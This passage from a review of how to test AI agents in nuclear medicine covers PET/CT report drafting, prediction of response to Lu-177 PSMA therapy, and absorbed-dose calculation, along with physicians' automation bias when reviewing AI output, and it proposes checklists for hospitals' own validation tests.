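Sensitivity is the share of patients with a finding whom the agent flags, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the agent clears. Both group patients by whether they have the finding, which a reviewer checking the agent's draft doesn't yet know. The reviewer needs the predictive values, which measure how often the draft is right. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the finding, here 84 ÷ (84 + 43) = 66.1% for lymph nodes. The negative predictive value is the share of cleared patients who don't have it, here 28 ÷ (28 + 15) = 65.1%.

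Drafts that call the nodes clear are therefore wrong for more than one patient in three, and more than half of the drafts that report distant metastases are wrong (43 of 76).

A reviewer would have had to correct a wrong nodal call in 58 patients (43 false, 15 missed) and a wrong metastatic call in 57 (43 false, 14 missed). Some patients probably had both, so the number with at least one error is between 58 and 115 out of 170. In lung cancer, a falsely reported metastasis can prevent a patient from getting a curative operation, and a missed one can lead to an operation that can't cure. False findings are easier to catch because the draft gives a location the reviewer can check. To catch missed findings, the reviewer has to search the whole scan as if there were no draft, while resisting automation bias.

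Predictive values also depend on how common metastases are among the patients. In Seoul, 28% of patients had distant metastases. Suppose another hospital uses the agent on 1,000 patients, 10% of whom have distant metastases, and sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The agent would flag 70 of the 100 patients with metastases and 315 of the 900 without. The positive predictive value would fall to 70 ÷ 385, or 18%, and the negative predictive value would rise to 95%. A hospital should therefore recalculate both values for its own patients before telling reviewers what to expect.

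### Why 170 out of 170 says little

The primary tumour result was the highest of the three but the least informative, because every patient had a tumour. A program that reported a lung tumour for every patient without reading the scans would also have scored 100%. Without tumour-free patients, the test could not measure how often the agent would report a tumour that wasn't there. The scoring was also generous, since the agent got credit for labelling at least one lesion in the lung or at its root as the primary tumour, even if the physician had described a different one.

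Scoring by patient may have inflated the other results too. The agent raised a false alarm about distant metastases in 35% of patients who had none. If false alarms were just as common in the 47 patients who had metastases, the agent would have flagged about 16 of them even if it had found no real metastases. By the same reasoning, it would have flagged 60 of the 99 patients with involved nodes through false alarms alone. Only a lesion-by-lesion comparison can show how many patients were flagged because the agent found a real lesion.

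An agent that makes no errors in a fair test may still make some on other patients. If its true error rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* patients is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. This result, called the rule of three, means that after *n* patients without an error, a hospital can be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than about 3/*n*. For 170 patients the limit is 1.8%, or about one missed tumour in 57 patients. To show that the rate is below one in 1,000, a hospital would need about 3,000 patients without an error. The rule assumes that future patients resemble those in the test.

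The same arithmetic applies to crashes, but the study's figures for them are inconsistent. Choi and colleagues report in their abstract that the agent completed the full workflow in all 170 examinations, but in their results they mention one failure and attribute such failures mainly to file problems, such as too little information to calculate SUVs. Both could be true if the agent fell back on visual reading and still produced a draft. A hospital that requires SUVs would count that run as a failure, which would raise the upper limit on the failure rate from 1.8% to about 2.8%. The team had also excluded incomplete scans and corrupted files, the cases most likely to stop an agent in routine use.

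### What the clinical report can and cannot prove

The team used the physician's report as the reference standard for scoring the agent. This is a sensible way to measure how often the agent disagrees with the hospital's own physicians, who would have to correct its drafts, but it can't show which of them was right.

Most of the agent's false alarms about lymph nodes came from faint uptake in the chest that the physician had attributed to inflammation or normal activity. Only a biopsy or later scans could show whether a few of those nodes contained cancer. If 5 of the 43 false alarms turned out to be cancer, the agent's specificity would rise from 39.4% to 42.4% (28 of 66), which is still poor. A metastasis that both the physician and the agent missed would count as a correct answer.

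Muneer, Saad and colleagues (2026) warn in *From task-specific AI to multimodal foundation models in PET/CT* that labels taken from reports inherit the omissions, hedging and habits of whoever wrote them. For example, if a report doesn't mention the left adrenal gland, the physician may have found it normal or may not have looked closely.

An agent with access to the patient record could also find the answer there. In *RADIANT-PET*, Wang, Jitwatcharakomol and colleagues (2026) had language models sort 740 bright spots from 20 lymphoma scans into tumour and normal uptake, using written descriptions of each spot. GPT-5.1's F1 score, which combines the share of tumours found with the share of tumour calls that are correct, was 0.65 without the clinical report and 0.76 with it. Supplying the report is legitimate if the aim is to measure tumour volume after a physician has read the scan. But an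 agent that drafts the report won't have it in real use, so having it during a test would make the agent look better than it is.

The Seoul agent's sensitivity for individual organs is also very uncertain because there were so few cases. It detected 2 of 11 adrenal metastases, which gives a 95% confidence interval for sensitivity of 2% to 52%. It detected none of the 3 brain metastases, but an agent with a sensitivity of 63% would still miss all three about one time in twenty.

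The brain result may also reflect the scan range. The CT ran from the base of the skull to the upper thigh, so most of the brain was probably outside the images. No reader could have found a metastasis there, and the physician must have known about it from another source, perhaps an MRI. Choi and colleagues instead attribute the result to FDG, which shows brain metastases poorly because healthy brain tissue takes up so much of it. That could explain a missed metastasis inside the scan range. Either way, an agent's draft should state that the scan did not cover the brain, or could not assess it reliably, and should never report "no brain metastases" by default.

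### Testing the written report

A draft also describes each lesion's location, size and tracer uptake, which Choi and colleagues did not score. The research on these details comes from single models that turn images into text, not from agents.

*PET2Rep* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 30 general and medical models on writing whole-body reports for 565 FDG scans. Muneer and colleagues report that the best model scored 26.8% overall, below the 27.5% for a fixed template that ignored the scan. The score combines several measures, so it isn't the percentage of reports that were correct.

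A template can do this well because most organs are normal in most patients, so a standard normal report shares many of its words with a real one. Word-overlap scores barely change if the "no" is dropped from "no abnormal uptake in the liver". Zhang and colleagues therefore also checked whether each report gave the right uptake level for 19 organs and regions. On that measure one model, InternVL3-38B, beat the template, with an F1 score of 25.5% against 22.5%, but its wording was much further from the real reports than the template's. Even this check is lenient, since it treats any organ the report leaves out as normal and ignores SUVs and lesion volumes.

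The test was unfair to the models in one respect, because they saw slices from only three positions in the body and could not detect a metastasis anywhere else. The models also date from 2023 to mid-2025, so their scores are a poor guide to what a current agent with the full scan can do. Nguyen (2025), in *Toward a Vision-Language Foundation Model for Medical Data*, found that extra training on Vietnamese PET/CT reports improved such models considerably, but they remained weak at diagnosing lung cancer.

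The template comparison is still worth copying. A program that answered "no distant metastases" for every patient in Seoul would have been right for 123 of 170 (72.4%), while the agent was right for 113 (66.5%). The agent is more useful, because the program would miss all 47 patients with metastases, but a hospital that looked only at overall accuracy would choose the program.

In *PETAR*, Maqbool, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked five nuclear medicine specialists to compare 116 lesion descriptions by their model with the originals, without telling them which was which. The specialists preferred the model's version 15 times and the original 47 times, and had no preference 54 times. The team reports that the model's version was preferred or equal in about 60% of cases. Counted the same way, the original was preferred or equal in 87%. When the specialists had a preference, they chose the original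 about three times out of four.

The comparison left out numerical errors because the model sometimes invents numbers. In one published example, the original describes a mass of lymph nodes in the neck measuring 6.3 × 3.5 cm with a maximum SUV of 14.7. The model gave 5.0 × 4.0 cm and 15.8. Maqbool and colleagues say that software can measure these values from the lesion's outline. That is reasonable, and the Seoul agent already calculates its SUVs with a tool. Somebody still has to test whether the report gives the right number for each lesion, especially for PSMA therapy, where the uptake helps decide who gets the drug.

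PETAR also received the outline of each lesion as input, so its reader study tested how well a model describes lesions that someone else had found, whereas the Seoul agent's main difficulty was deciding which bright spots were cancer.

*A Unified Vision-Language Model for PSMA PET/CT Report Generation, Visual Question Answering* (Xing, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest work to the case of the man with prostate cancer. Xing and colleagues trained a model on PSMA scans and their clinical reports, then tested it on 1,150 other scans. It scored 36.2 on BLEU, a measure of word overlap, compared with 27.4 for an earlier PET/CT model. That gain may mean little to a physician, because when Maqbool and colleagues compared automatic scores with their specialists' ratings, BLEU had a correlation of only 0.21 (1 is perfect agreement). The best automatic score, GREEN, reached 0.59. Xing and colleagues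 plan studies with physicians but have not yet reported any.

The team also gave the model multiple-choice questions about the scans, and it answered 83.6% correctly. A comparison model built for CT, which doesn't show PSMA, answered 70.9% correctly, so many of the questions must be answerable without the PSMA signal. In a separate test on other patients' scans, the new model outlined lesions with an F1 score of about 0.74, counting any overlap as a hit. Because the reports and the outlines came from different patients, the team could not check whether a lesion the model outlines also appears in its text.

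### A checklist for a hospital's own test

A hospital can use these studies to plan its own retrospective test. Some of the items below also appear in MOSAIC-PET, an evaluation framework that Muneer and colleagues have proposed but nobody has validated. Passing the test would justify a silent run on current patients, but not clinical use.

- Fix the agent's version, the questions and the acceptable error rates before anyone sees a result. Work out the number of patients as well. Measuring a specificity near 40% to within 5 percentage points takes about 370 patients without the finding. Seoul had 71 for lymph nodes, which gives a margin of 11 points.
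- Take consecutive patients, including some without cancer and some with incomplete files. Count every run that fails, and score drafts from a fallback method separately.
- Keep the test patients out of anything the developers used for training. The team behind *Vision-Language Models for Automated 3D PET/CT Report Generation* kept all of a patient's scans together, trained on earlier patients and tested on later ones, then added 135 scans from Germany. A hospital should not test the Seoul agent on the public AutoPET scans, because its lesion tool was developed for them.
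- Block access to the original report and to everything written after the scan.
- Ask two physicians to read the scans again without seeing the agent's draft, and use biopsies or later scans where they exist. Record which lesions lie inside the scan range.
- Score each lesion as well as each patient, including its location. For SUVs, Muneer and colleagues recommend a Bland–Altman analysis, which gives the average difference between two sets of measurements and the range that contains about 95% of the differences.
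- Compare the agent with a fixed answer that ignores the scan.
- Run a sample of cases several times, because an agent may choose a different tool on the second run.
- Let physicians grade the drafts, preferably from more than one hospital. In *Conceptual proposal for LLM-generated FDG PET/CT follow-up reports in melanoma*, GPT-4o approved all 27 reports on all four quality questions. Specialists from the hospital itself answered yes about 71% of the time, and outside specialists about 90%. The reports came from written prompts, without images.
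- Report the results separately for each scanner and image reconstruction method. The Seoul study used three scanners, all made by Siemens. Choi and Na also co-founded Portrai, a company among the study's affiliations, so a repeat by an unconnected hospital would be valuable.
- Test each tracer separately, because normal uptake differs between tracers. The rule of three applies to each group on its own, so 30 PSMA scans without an error still leave room for an error rate of 10%.
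- Include scans that the agent should refuse, such as a file without the patient's weight, a PET and CT from different people, severe movement between the two scans, or a tracer on which nobody has tested it. The right output is to stop and give the reason. The Seoul agent instead drafts from a visual reading when it can't calculate SUVs, which may be acceptable for a lung cancer draft that makes this clear, but not for one that feeds a fixed SUV cut-off. Count the good scans it refuses too, since an agent that refuses everything makes no reading errors.

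## Testing an agent that recommends treatment or calculates a dose

A physician can check an agent's draft scan report against the images, but can't tell by looking whether a kidney dose of 3.2 Gy is correct, or a prediction that a patient won't respond to treatment. A hospital has to test the agent's predictions against what happened to past patients, and its doses against a separate calculation. The published tests leave large gaps for both tasks.

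### How TheraAgent reaches a prediction

Chen and colleagues built TheraAgent to predict, before a man starts Lu-177 PSMA therapy, whether his PSA will drop by at least half within two treatment cycles and whether he will live for more than 12 months. PSA is a blood protein that rises and falls with the amount of prostate cancer.

Three copies of GPT-4o, which the team calls expert agents, each read one kind of document. The "radiologist" extracts the PSMA level and the sites of metastases from the scan report, the "biochemist" extracts the blood values, and the "oncologist" extracts earlier treatments and general fitness from the clinical notes. Each also estimates its confidence in its extraction as a score between 0 and 1. A fourth copy merges the three results, giving more weight to those with higher scores. Chen and colleagues don't report whether extractions with higher scores are more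 often correct. A hospital should check the extracted facts against the documents before it looks at any prediction.

The agent then draws on a case memory and a library of publications. The case memory holds the profiles and outcomes of earlier patients. The agent retrieves the most similar cases and calculates how many of those patients responded. When at least three patients share a combination of features, the memory also stores their response rate as a "learned pattern". The library contains 23 publications on the drug, centred on the VISION and TheraP trials. The language model uses the patient's profile, the similar cases and the trial passages to answer each question yes or no, and cites its sources.

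Both kinds of evidence contain mistakes in the paper's own examples. One learned pattern includes a response rate of 77.8% for eight patients with high PSMA and no liver metastases, seven of whom responded. Seven of eight is 87.5%, and 77.8% is seven of nine, so either the count or the division is wrong. Even a rate of 87.5% in eight patients has a 95% confidence interval from 47% to nearly 100%.

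The trial example has a worse problem, because the retrieved passage misreports the results of TheraP. The trial found response rates of 66% with lutetium and 37% with the chemotherapy drug cabazitaxel, but the passage gives these as the rates for patients with high and low PSMA uptake. An agent that cites the passage would present a comparison of two drugs as evidence about uptake. Citations help only if somebody opens the source, so a test should score them separately from the predictions.

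### What 35 patients can show

All 35 real patients came from one hospital. The first row of percentages below comes from predicting the more common outcome for every man, without using any information about him.

| | PSA falls by half | Lives over 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Men with this outcome | 18 of 35 | 22 of 35 |
| Always guessing the commoner outcome | 51.4% | 62.9% |
| GPT-4o alone | 48.6% | 48.6% |
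| GPT-4o with the same publications | 65.7% | 65.7% |
| TheraAgent | 77.1% (27 of 35) | 74.3% (26 of 35) |
| 95% confidence interval for TheraAgent | 60% to 90% | 57% to 88% |

For PSA, the whole interval lies above the 51.4% from guessing, so the agent probably extracts something useful from the records. For survival, the interval includes 62.9%, and the agent got only four more men right than a fixed "yes" would have. Plain GPT-4o did worse than guessing, so comparing the agent with it makes the agent look better than it should.

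Chen and colleagues also switched off parts of the agent to see what each contributed. Without the case memory, it got three fewer PSA predictions and one fewer survival prediction right. Without the trial publications, it got two fewer PSA predictions right and the same number of survival predictions. These differences of one to three patients are too small to show which parts are useful.

The type of error also matters, but the paper doesn't break the results down by type. It does give F1 scores of 81.2% for PSA and 82.9% for survival. No division of 35 patients exactly matches both these scores and the reported accuracies. In the closest match for survival, the agent predicts that 31 men will live at least a year and identifies only 4 of the 13 who died sooner. In the closest match for PSA, it identifies 10 of the 17 men who didn't respond. If these reconstructions are right, most of the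 agent's errors are overly optimistic predictions. It would rarely keep a man from a drug that works for him, but it would miss many of the men whom the team hopes to spare useless treatment.

Chen and colleagues also don't explain how they kept the man being tested, and his outcome, out of the agent's memory of past cases. Patterns in the memory can be built from as few as three patients, so if he were included, he could supply a third of the evidence for his own prediction. A hospital should remove each test patient from the memory and recalculate every pattern before testing the agent on him, or fill the memory with patients from earlier years and test on patients from later ones. It should also freeze the memory during the test, since the design lets it grow as outcomes arrive.

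The agent scored 87.0% on the 400 synthetic patients. The researchers drew patient characteristics and outcomes from VISION and TheraP statistics and had Claude Opus 4.6 write the matching medical documents. But the agent's library centres on the same two trials. If the synthetic men with liver metastases were generated to die sooner, and the agent looks up the same pattern, a correct answer shows that the lookup works but not that the pattern holds for a real patient, who may also have heart failure or a badly written scan report.

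A sample of 400 synthetic patients reduces the statistical uncertainty to about three percentage points either way, but only for patients from the same generator. The synthetic cases also seem easier, since plain GPT-4o scored 66.8% on them and 48.6% on real patients. Synthetic cases are more useful for finding faults. On 80 cases written to mislead, TheraAgent scored 78.8% and plain GPT-4o scored 40.0%, so TheraAgent's added structure seems to help when the obvious reading of a record is wrong.

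### Response is not the same as benefit

Even if a later version predicted both outcomes perfectly, it wouldn't show who should have the drug, because that depends on what would happen without the drug.

In one hypothetical group of 100 men, 80 would be alive after a year with the drug and 75 without it. In another group of 100, 45 would be alive with it and 25 without. The drug therefore keeps 5 more men alive in the first group and 20 more in the second. But an accurate survival predictor would predict that most men in the first group will survive the year and most in the second will not. A department that treated only the men predicted to survive would withhold the drug from most of the second group, which benefits more from it.

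A PSA response comes closer to measuring the drug's effect, since PSA rarely halves by itself in men whose cancer is growing. But 37% of men given the alternative, cabazitaxel, in TheraP also had a PSA response. And a man whose PSA falls by 40% counts as a non-responder, although his disease may have slowed.

The test also left out men whom physicians had turned down for the drug and men who stopped after one injection, because all 35 men in it had received several cycles. An agent that helps select patients will have to assess such men. To measure benefit, researchers would need to run the agent on records from a randomized trial, with the treatment arm hidden, and check whether the drug's advantage over the comparison treatment is larger in men who got a "yes" from the agent than in men who got a "no". Until then, a hospital could show physicians the facts the agent extracted and similar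 cases, but not its yes-or-no answer.

### Chatbots that answer treatment questions

A physician might also ask a chatbot about a therapy. *Optimizing theranostics chatbots with context-augmented large language models* (Koller, Clement and colleagues, 2025) tested five language models from May 2024 on 35 questions, each in English and German. Theranostics means using the same molecular target for the scan and the treatment. Most questions concerned a lutetium therapy for neuroendocrine tumours, not prostate cancer. The models answered either from their training alone or with passages that software retrieved from 197 research papers, using a simple or a more elaborate search.

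A group of 45 people, only six of them health professionals, tended to prefer the answers written without any papers. A second group, made up of experts in the field, preferred the answers from the elaborate search to those from the simple one. The experts never saw the answers written without papers, so the two groups weren't choosing between the same answers. Gemini 1.5 left 51 of 70 questions unanswered with the simple search and about 28 with the elaborate one, which might be a fault or good behaviour, depending on whether the papers contained the answer. GPT-4 cited about nine sources from outside the supplied set with the simple search and four with the elaborate one.

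The models are now long out of date, but the method still has a gap because nobody compared the advice with a correct answer. *RadOnc-Agent* (Jiang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a better way to test an agent in external radiotherapy, where a machine aims radiation at the patient from outside. The test has 300 questions about when to give radiotherapy, including 60 that the agent's guideline library could not answer. Two radiation oncologists who did not see the agent's output decided the right answers, the supporting passages and which questions the agent should refuse. A nuclear medicine department could write a similar test from its own guidelines, with questions such as whether a man with a creatinine clearance of 28 mL a minute can have his next dose.

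### From a scan to an absorbed dose

The inputs make an absorbed dose calculation difficult to test, although it uses a formula and should be easier to test than a prediction. After a lutetium injection, the department uses SPECT, a three-dimensional scan from a gamma camera, to measure where the drug went. The calculation then has four steps.

The first step converts the camera's counts into activity. Staff scan a container with a known activity and divide the counts per second by that activity in megabecquerels. A typical result is about 10.5 counts per second per MBq, so an organ that gives 1,050 counts per second holds about 100 MBq. Next, a person or a program outlines the organ to measure its activity and, usually from the CT, its mass. The department repeats the scan over several days and fits a curve to the activity measurements. The area under the curve is the total number of decays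 in the organ. Finally, software multiplies the decays by an S value, the dose that one decay delivers to the organ, and adjusts the result for the organ's mass.

The full calculation for the man in the earlier example uses invented measurements. His kidneys together weigh 310 g and initially hold 200 MBq. This activity halves every 40 hours through decay and excretion combined.

Decays = 200 × 10⁶ per second × (40 × 3,600 seconds) ÷ ln 2 = 4.15 × 10¹³

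Each lutetium decay leaves about 2.36 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules in nearby tissue. The kidneys therefore absorb 0.98 joules. Dividing that by their mass of 0.31 kg gives an absorbed dose of 3.2 Gy.

That is close to the average for real patients. *Renal and Multiorgan Safety of 177Lu-PSMA-617*, the dosimetry part of the VISION trial, reports a mean kidney dose of 0.43 Gy per GBq in the first cycle, close to the label's figure. At that rate, one standard injection delivers 3.18 Gy and six deliver 19.1 Gy. The table shows how common mistakes change that result.

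| Mistake | Kidney dose per injection | Over six injections |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.18 Gy | 19.1 Gy |
| Kidney mass 20% too low | 3.98 Gy | 23.9 Gy |
| 200 mCi entered as 200 MBq | 0.086 Gy | 0.5 Gy |
| 7,400 MBq entered as 7,400 mCi | 118 Gy | 706 Gy |

The mass error is the most dangerous because the answer looks reasonable. Using 80% of the true kidney mass raises the calculated dose by 25%. That puts the man above 23 Gy, a kidney limit that many departments take from external radiotherapy, and he might lose his sixth injection. The error arises when the activity comes from one outline and the mass comes from another outline or a textbook. If a program misses a fifth of the kidney but uses the same outline for both, the activity and the mass fall by about the same proportion and the dose barely changes.

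Confusing mCi with MBq changes the answer by a factor of 37, because 1 mCi is 37 MBq. The table assumes that the software multiplies the injected activity by an average coefficient. If the software instead calculates the dose from real scans, the kidney dose is still correct at 3.18 Gy, but dividing it by the wrong activity of 0.2 GBq gives a coefficient of 15.9 Gy per GBq, and any plan based on that coefficient will be wrong. A plausibility check catches the error in both cases if it covers the coefficient as well as the dose.

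Reusing DosimeTron for therapy could cause another mistake. Unless the user supplies a biological half-life, it assumes activity disappears only by radioactive decay. This does limited harm with PET tracers, which decay within hours. But lutetium decays over days, and the kidneys excrete most of the drug long before half the lutetium has decayed. If DosimeTron's formula started from a single scan of this man at 24 hours, it would give 2.6 to 2.9 times the correct kidney dose.

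### How much experts disagree

Before comparing an agent with an expert, a hospital should know how closely experts agree with each other. In a study that involved no agent, Timmermans, Privé and colleagues gave three experienced centres the same scans of ten men who had received the drug (*Inter-center variability of dosimetry methodology and the impact on reported absorbed dose*, 2026). Each man had five scans in the week after the injection, more than most hospitals would do.

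The centres still disagreed. The standard deviation between them was typically 17% of the mean for the kidneys, 21% for the liver, 36% for the salivary glands and 72% for tumours. For the kidneys, the highest and lowest results typically differed by 0.20 Gy per GBq, or 8.9 Gy over six full injections. The tumour figure would probably have been higher if two of the centres had not worked out the tumour volumes together.

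Other groups have measured the steps one at a time, also mostly without AI. For *Multicenter Comparison of Radionuclide Calibrators and SPECT/CT Protocols for Quantitative 177Lu Imaging*, Claeys, Baete and colleagues (2026) sent containers with known lutetium activities to eight Belgian hospitals. The American Society of Nuclear Medicine and Molecular Imaging ran an international challenge using scans of two patients treated with a related lutetium drug. *An international study of factors affecting variability of dosimetry calculations, part 5* (Kurkowska, Dewaraja and colleagues, 2026) analyses the outlines from that challenge. *Part 4* covers the curves, and *Part 3* the conversion to dose.

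| Step | Kidneys or large container | Tumours or small spheres | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts to activity | −2% to +18% | −33% to +26% | Error against the known activity |
| Outline | 2% to 11% | 3% to 22% | Spread that outlining added |
| Time-activity curve | Under 1% to under 10% | Up to 25% | Spread between participants |
| Decays to dose | Within 7% | Within 7% | Spread between participants |

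"Spread" here is half the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles, divided by their midpoint, so a quarter of the results lie further out on each side. The last step, which involves most of the physics, adds the least spread. The exception was the liver, with a spread of up to 36%, mainly because some participants counted the tumours inside it as liver and others didn't. The type of scan affects the dose more than any of these differences. According to *Part 2*, flat gamma-camera images gave organ doses about 60% lower.

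Errors in different steps can also cancel each other out. When Timmermans and colleagues made all three centres use the same organ volumes, agreement improved for the liver and tumours but got worse for the kidneys, where the variation rose from 17% to 20%. The centres' differences in volume had been offsetting their differences in activity. An agent that improves one step can therefore move the final dose further from a hospital's earlier results, and staff could mistake this for a fault.

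Automatic outlines can also be wrong. The challenge organizers supplied kidney outlines from an AI program as the common standard, and Kurkowska and colleagues report that these wrongly included several cysts inside the kidneys. A cyst adds mass but takes up little of the drug, so including it lowers the calculated dose.

The scanner also passes on errors from the dose calibrator, because most hospitals use their own calibrator to prepare the reference container. Claeys and colleagues found that calibrator readings of the same lutetium differed by up to 11% between hospitals. If a calibrator reads 7% high, every organ dose comes out 7% high. The dose coefficient in Gy per GBq still looks normal, because the calibrator's reading of the injected activity is also 7% high.

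### Predicting the dose before treatment

These calculations come after the first injection. An agent that helped to choose the activity for that injection would have to predict the dose from a diagnostic scan. The main evidence for such predictions is still Abdollahi and colleagues' test on simulated patients, in which the lowest average error for tumours was 8%.

The conditions favoured the prediction program. One mathematical model of the body generated both the tracer data and the lutetium doses, so the program only had to learn that model's rules. It also received complete curves of tracer uptake over time, whereas a routine PSMA PET provides a single image about an hour after injection. Results were best with a copper-64 tracer and more variable with the gallium-68 tracer used in VISION. The team concludes that the diagnostic scan can reliably replace measurement after therapy, but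 simulated patients cannot establish this. *Mathematical and Computational Nuclear Oncology* (Ryhiner, Song and colleagues, 2025) is more cautious about such computer models of patients. In its roadmap, extensive simulated trials come before clinical trials and help to design them.

A little evidence from real patients comes from radioiodine therapy for thyroid disease, again with single-task programs. Obrycka, Abdelrazek and colleagues (2026), in *From Patient Selection to Surveillance*, reviewed 24 studies, most of them retrospective and from one centre. In one, a neural network estimated the highest safe activity from two days of measurements instead of four. Its estimates were generally within 10% of the full calculation, but it was tested on only 13 patients. In another, a program estimated organ doses from flat images to within 15% of a detailed simulation for most tissues.

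A prediction should also be more accurate than assuming that every patient receives the average dose. Kidney doses vary so much between patients that the average is often far off. *A phase II study evaluating pharmacokinetics and dosimetry of 177Lu-PSMA-617 radioligand therapy* found a mean kidney dose of 0.56 Gy per GBq in Chinese patients, but 0.76, 1.0 and 1.1 in three of them. At 1.1 Gy per GBq, each injection delivers 8.1 Gy to the kidneys and six deliver 49 Gy. A program whose estimates cluster around the average could have an acceptable mean error and still underestimate that patient's dose badly, so the test should report the worst errors as well as the typical one.

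### Setting a tolerance and recalculating independently

The right tolerance depends on what the hospital is comparing and how it will use the result. The following limits are a proposal based on the figures above, not a published standard.

- For the same scans, outlines and curve, the agent's kidney dose should be within 5% of the reference. With identical inputs, little is left to disagree about.
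- For the complete calculation, the kidney dose should be within 10% of a result that the hospital's physicists agreed on using one written method. The average patient ends at 19.1 Gy, so an overestimate of about 20% would take him past 23 Gy. Results from other hospitals are a poor yardstick here, since expert centres differ by more than 10%.
- For tumours, the department should first agree on outlines. Until then, it shouldn't let a tumour dose set the activity.
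- Units, patient identity, drug and injection time allow no errors at all.

If an agent makes no kidney dose error above 10% in sixty consecutive patients, the true rate of such errors could still be about 5%, by the rule of three. A physicist should therefore continue to check any patient whose total kidney dose comes within 10% of the limit.

A reference calculation can reveal an agent's error only if it doesn't make the same error. Tzanis and colleagues compared the agent DosimeTron with OpenDose3D, an established program that a person operates, on 114 scans. The two programs' results typically differed by 2.5%, and the difference stayed below 5% for 19 of 22 organs. This is good evidence that DosimeTron did the physics calculations correctly. But both programs read the same scan files and used TotalSegmentator to outline the organs, so a wrong scanner calibration or a badly outlined kidney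 would have affected both equally.

The comparison also covered only the dose rate at the moment of the scan, not the calculation of a total dose from it. For that step, DosimeTron offers two standard assumptions, which either count decays only from the scan onwards or extrapolate back to the injection. For gallium-68 scans, the average right kidney dose was 23.8 mGy under the first assumption and 46.6 mGy under the second. The 2.5% difference between programs is unimportant compared with this roughly twofold difference.

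An independent recalculation should take the injected activity from the dose calibrator's record, not from the scan file. It should use an outline that a physicist has drawn or corrected, and a different program should fit the curve. The short kidney formula above is enough to reveal a unit error, an omitted biological half-life or a mass that doesn't match the outline, so the check doesn't need another full simulation, which took OpenDose3D almost seven hours per patient. If the two results differ by more than the tolerance, a physicist should find the cause, because averaging the results would hide it.

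### Right tool, finished job, right answer

Developers often report how reliably their agents run. Tzanis and colleagues, for instance, saw no failed runs and no invented output. The test of RadOnc-Agent, from the Mayo Clinic in Arizona, shows that such figures leave much about an agent's performance unmeasured. This agent uses GPT-5.2 to choose among 26 functions, such as outlining organs or assessing whether a patient needs a new treatment plan.

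Jiang and colleagues first measured whether the agent picked the right function for a single request, which it did in 98.79% of 7,800 runs. They then gave it workflows from the records of 60 past patients, and it completed 96.67% of 360 runs. A run counted as completed if every required function returned a result that the software could read, so an outline around the wrong organ would have counted.

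Longer jobs failed more often. The agent completed 92.67% of the invented cases that ran from the treatment decision to follow-up, which required almost seven calls each. If each of seven steps succeeds 98.79% of the time, all seven would succeed in about 92% of cases, so even a small error rate per step matters in a long chain. But across all the invented workflows, most failures occurred because results didn't reach the next function or steps were in the wrong order. Tests of single requests can't reveal these failures.

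The study came closest to testing clinical correctness in these workflows with the question of a new treatment plan. The agent's answer matched the record for 55 of 60 patients, while answering "no new plan" for everyone would have matched 36. But the record only shows whether the patient later got a new plan, and Jiang and colleagues state that they did not use the record to judge whether that was appropriate. If a patient needed a new plan but never got one, an agent that flagged the need would be marked wrong.

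An agent calculating a kidney dose can choose the correct dosimetry tool, finish without an error and still return 3.98 Gy for a man whose kidneys received 3.18 Gy. It would score 100% for tool choice and for completion, but its dose would be about 25% too high, which is outside the 10% tolerance.

Jiang and colleagues also removed a required piece of information from 520 requests and ran each three times. In 44 of the 1,560 runs, the agent tried to continue without it, and a fixed check outside the language model blocked all 44. In another test, they swapped patient, course or plan identifiers in 360 runs. No mismatched request went through with the checks on, but 343 did with them off. A hospital can test a dose agent in a similar way by deleting the injection time, removing one of the scans, or pairing one patient's SPECT with another's CT, and counting how often the agent still returns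 a dose.

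## Expert review of the agent's findings, and when it fails

Fixed checks can stop an agent from calculating a dose without an injection time or with another patient's scan, but they can't establish whether a bright spot in the pelvis is a metastasis or urine. The department relies on the physician who reviews the draft to judge that, and experiments show that physicians often accept wrong suggestions. The studies of nuclear medicine agents did not test reviewers, so the evidence comes from one PET study of pre-drawn tumour outlines, from studies of other kinds of imaging, and from studies of language models that answer written cases.

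### What the reviewer has to look for

When the agent reports a false finding, the physician knows where to check because the draft gives a location. If the draft reports a metastasis in a left pelvic lymph node, the physician opens the PET and CT there, looks for a node on the CT and considers whether bowel or urine in the ureter could explain the uptake. This checking takes longer as the number of findings grows. *A fully automated AI-based method for tumour detection and quantification* describes a single-task program for PSMA-1007 scans that wrongly marked an average of 1.08 lymph node metastases per patient, down from 2.85 in an earlier version. A reviewer would have to dismiss about one false node per scan.

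The same program was worse than physicians at finding bone metastases. A reviewer can find a lesion the program missed only by searching the whole scan, and people seem to find it hard to keep up such a search. *Improved Efficiency and Lesion Detection in Small Bowel Capsule Endoscopy* tested software that marks lesions in video from a swallowed camera. Readers found 98.8% of 1,550 lesions with the software and 86.4% without it. But when they used the software, they recorded only lesions it had marked. This did little harm because the software missed so few. The Seoul agent missed distant metastases in 14 of 47 patients, and a reviewer who only checked its findings would miss them too.

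To catch a wrong number, the reviewer has to look outside the image. Elnaeem (2026), in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, advises ultrasound staff to treat every automated measurement as preliminary, check that the software measured the right structure, ask whether the value is plausible, and measure again if in doubt. The SUV of 6.9 from the mistyped weight would pass these checks, because the outline is in the right place, the value is plausible, and the same software would produce it again. The reviewer has to check the original records, although an unusually low SUV in the liver or the parotid can also reveal the error.

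### A PET study with planted errors

Frood, Willaime and colleagues (2024), in *Comparative effectiveness of standard vs. AI-assisted PET/CT reading workflow*, planted errors in tumour outlines on lymphoma scans without telling the radiologists reading them. Nine radiologists, three of them trainees, at three British centres each reported 15 scans. Six weeks later they reported the same scans again, this time with the outlines already drawn. The outlines appeared as AI output, although a radiologist had prepared them. Five scans had correct outlines, five had extra outlines around normal uptake such as brown fat or the tonsils, and five lacked outlines for some of the disease.

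After each scan, the readers answered a questionnaire that included whether the AI had missed or wrongly added disease. They did not notice the planted error in 19 of 88 readings. The error was a false outline in 14 of these and a missing outline in five. Trainees missed 13 of the 19 errors.

Fewer errors reached the reports, where the planted error affected the content of eight out of 88. In five of these, the reader misread a false outline, and in the other three, all by trainees, the reader overlooked disease that the outlines had left out. The paper's discussion states that AI assistance never adversely influenced a reader, which doesn't fit those eight reports.

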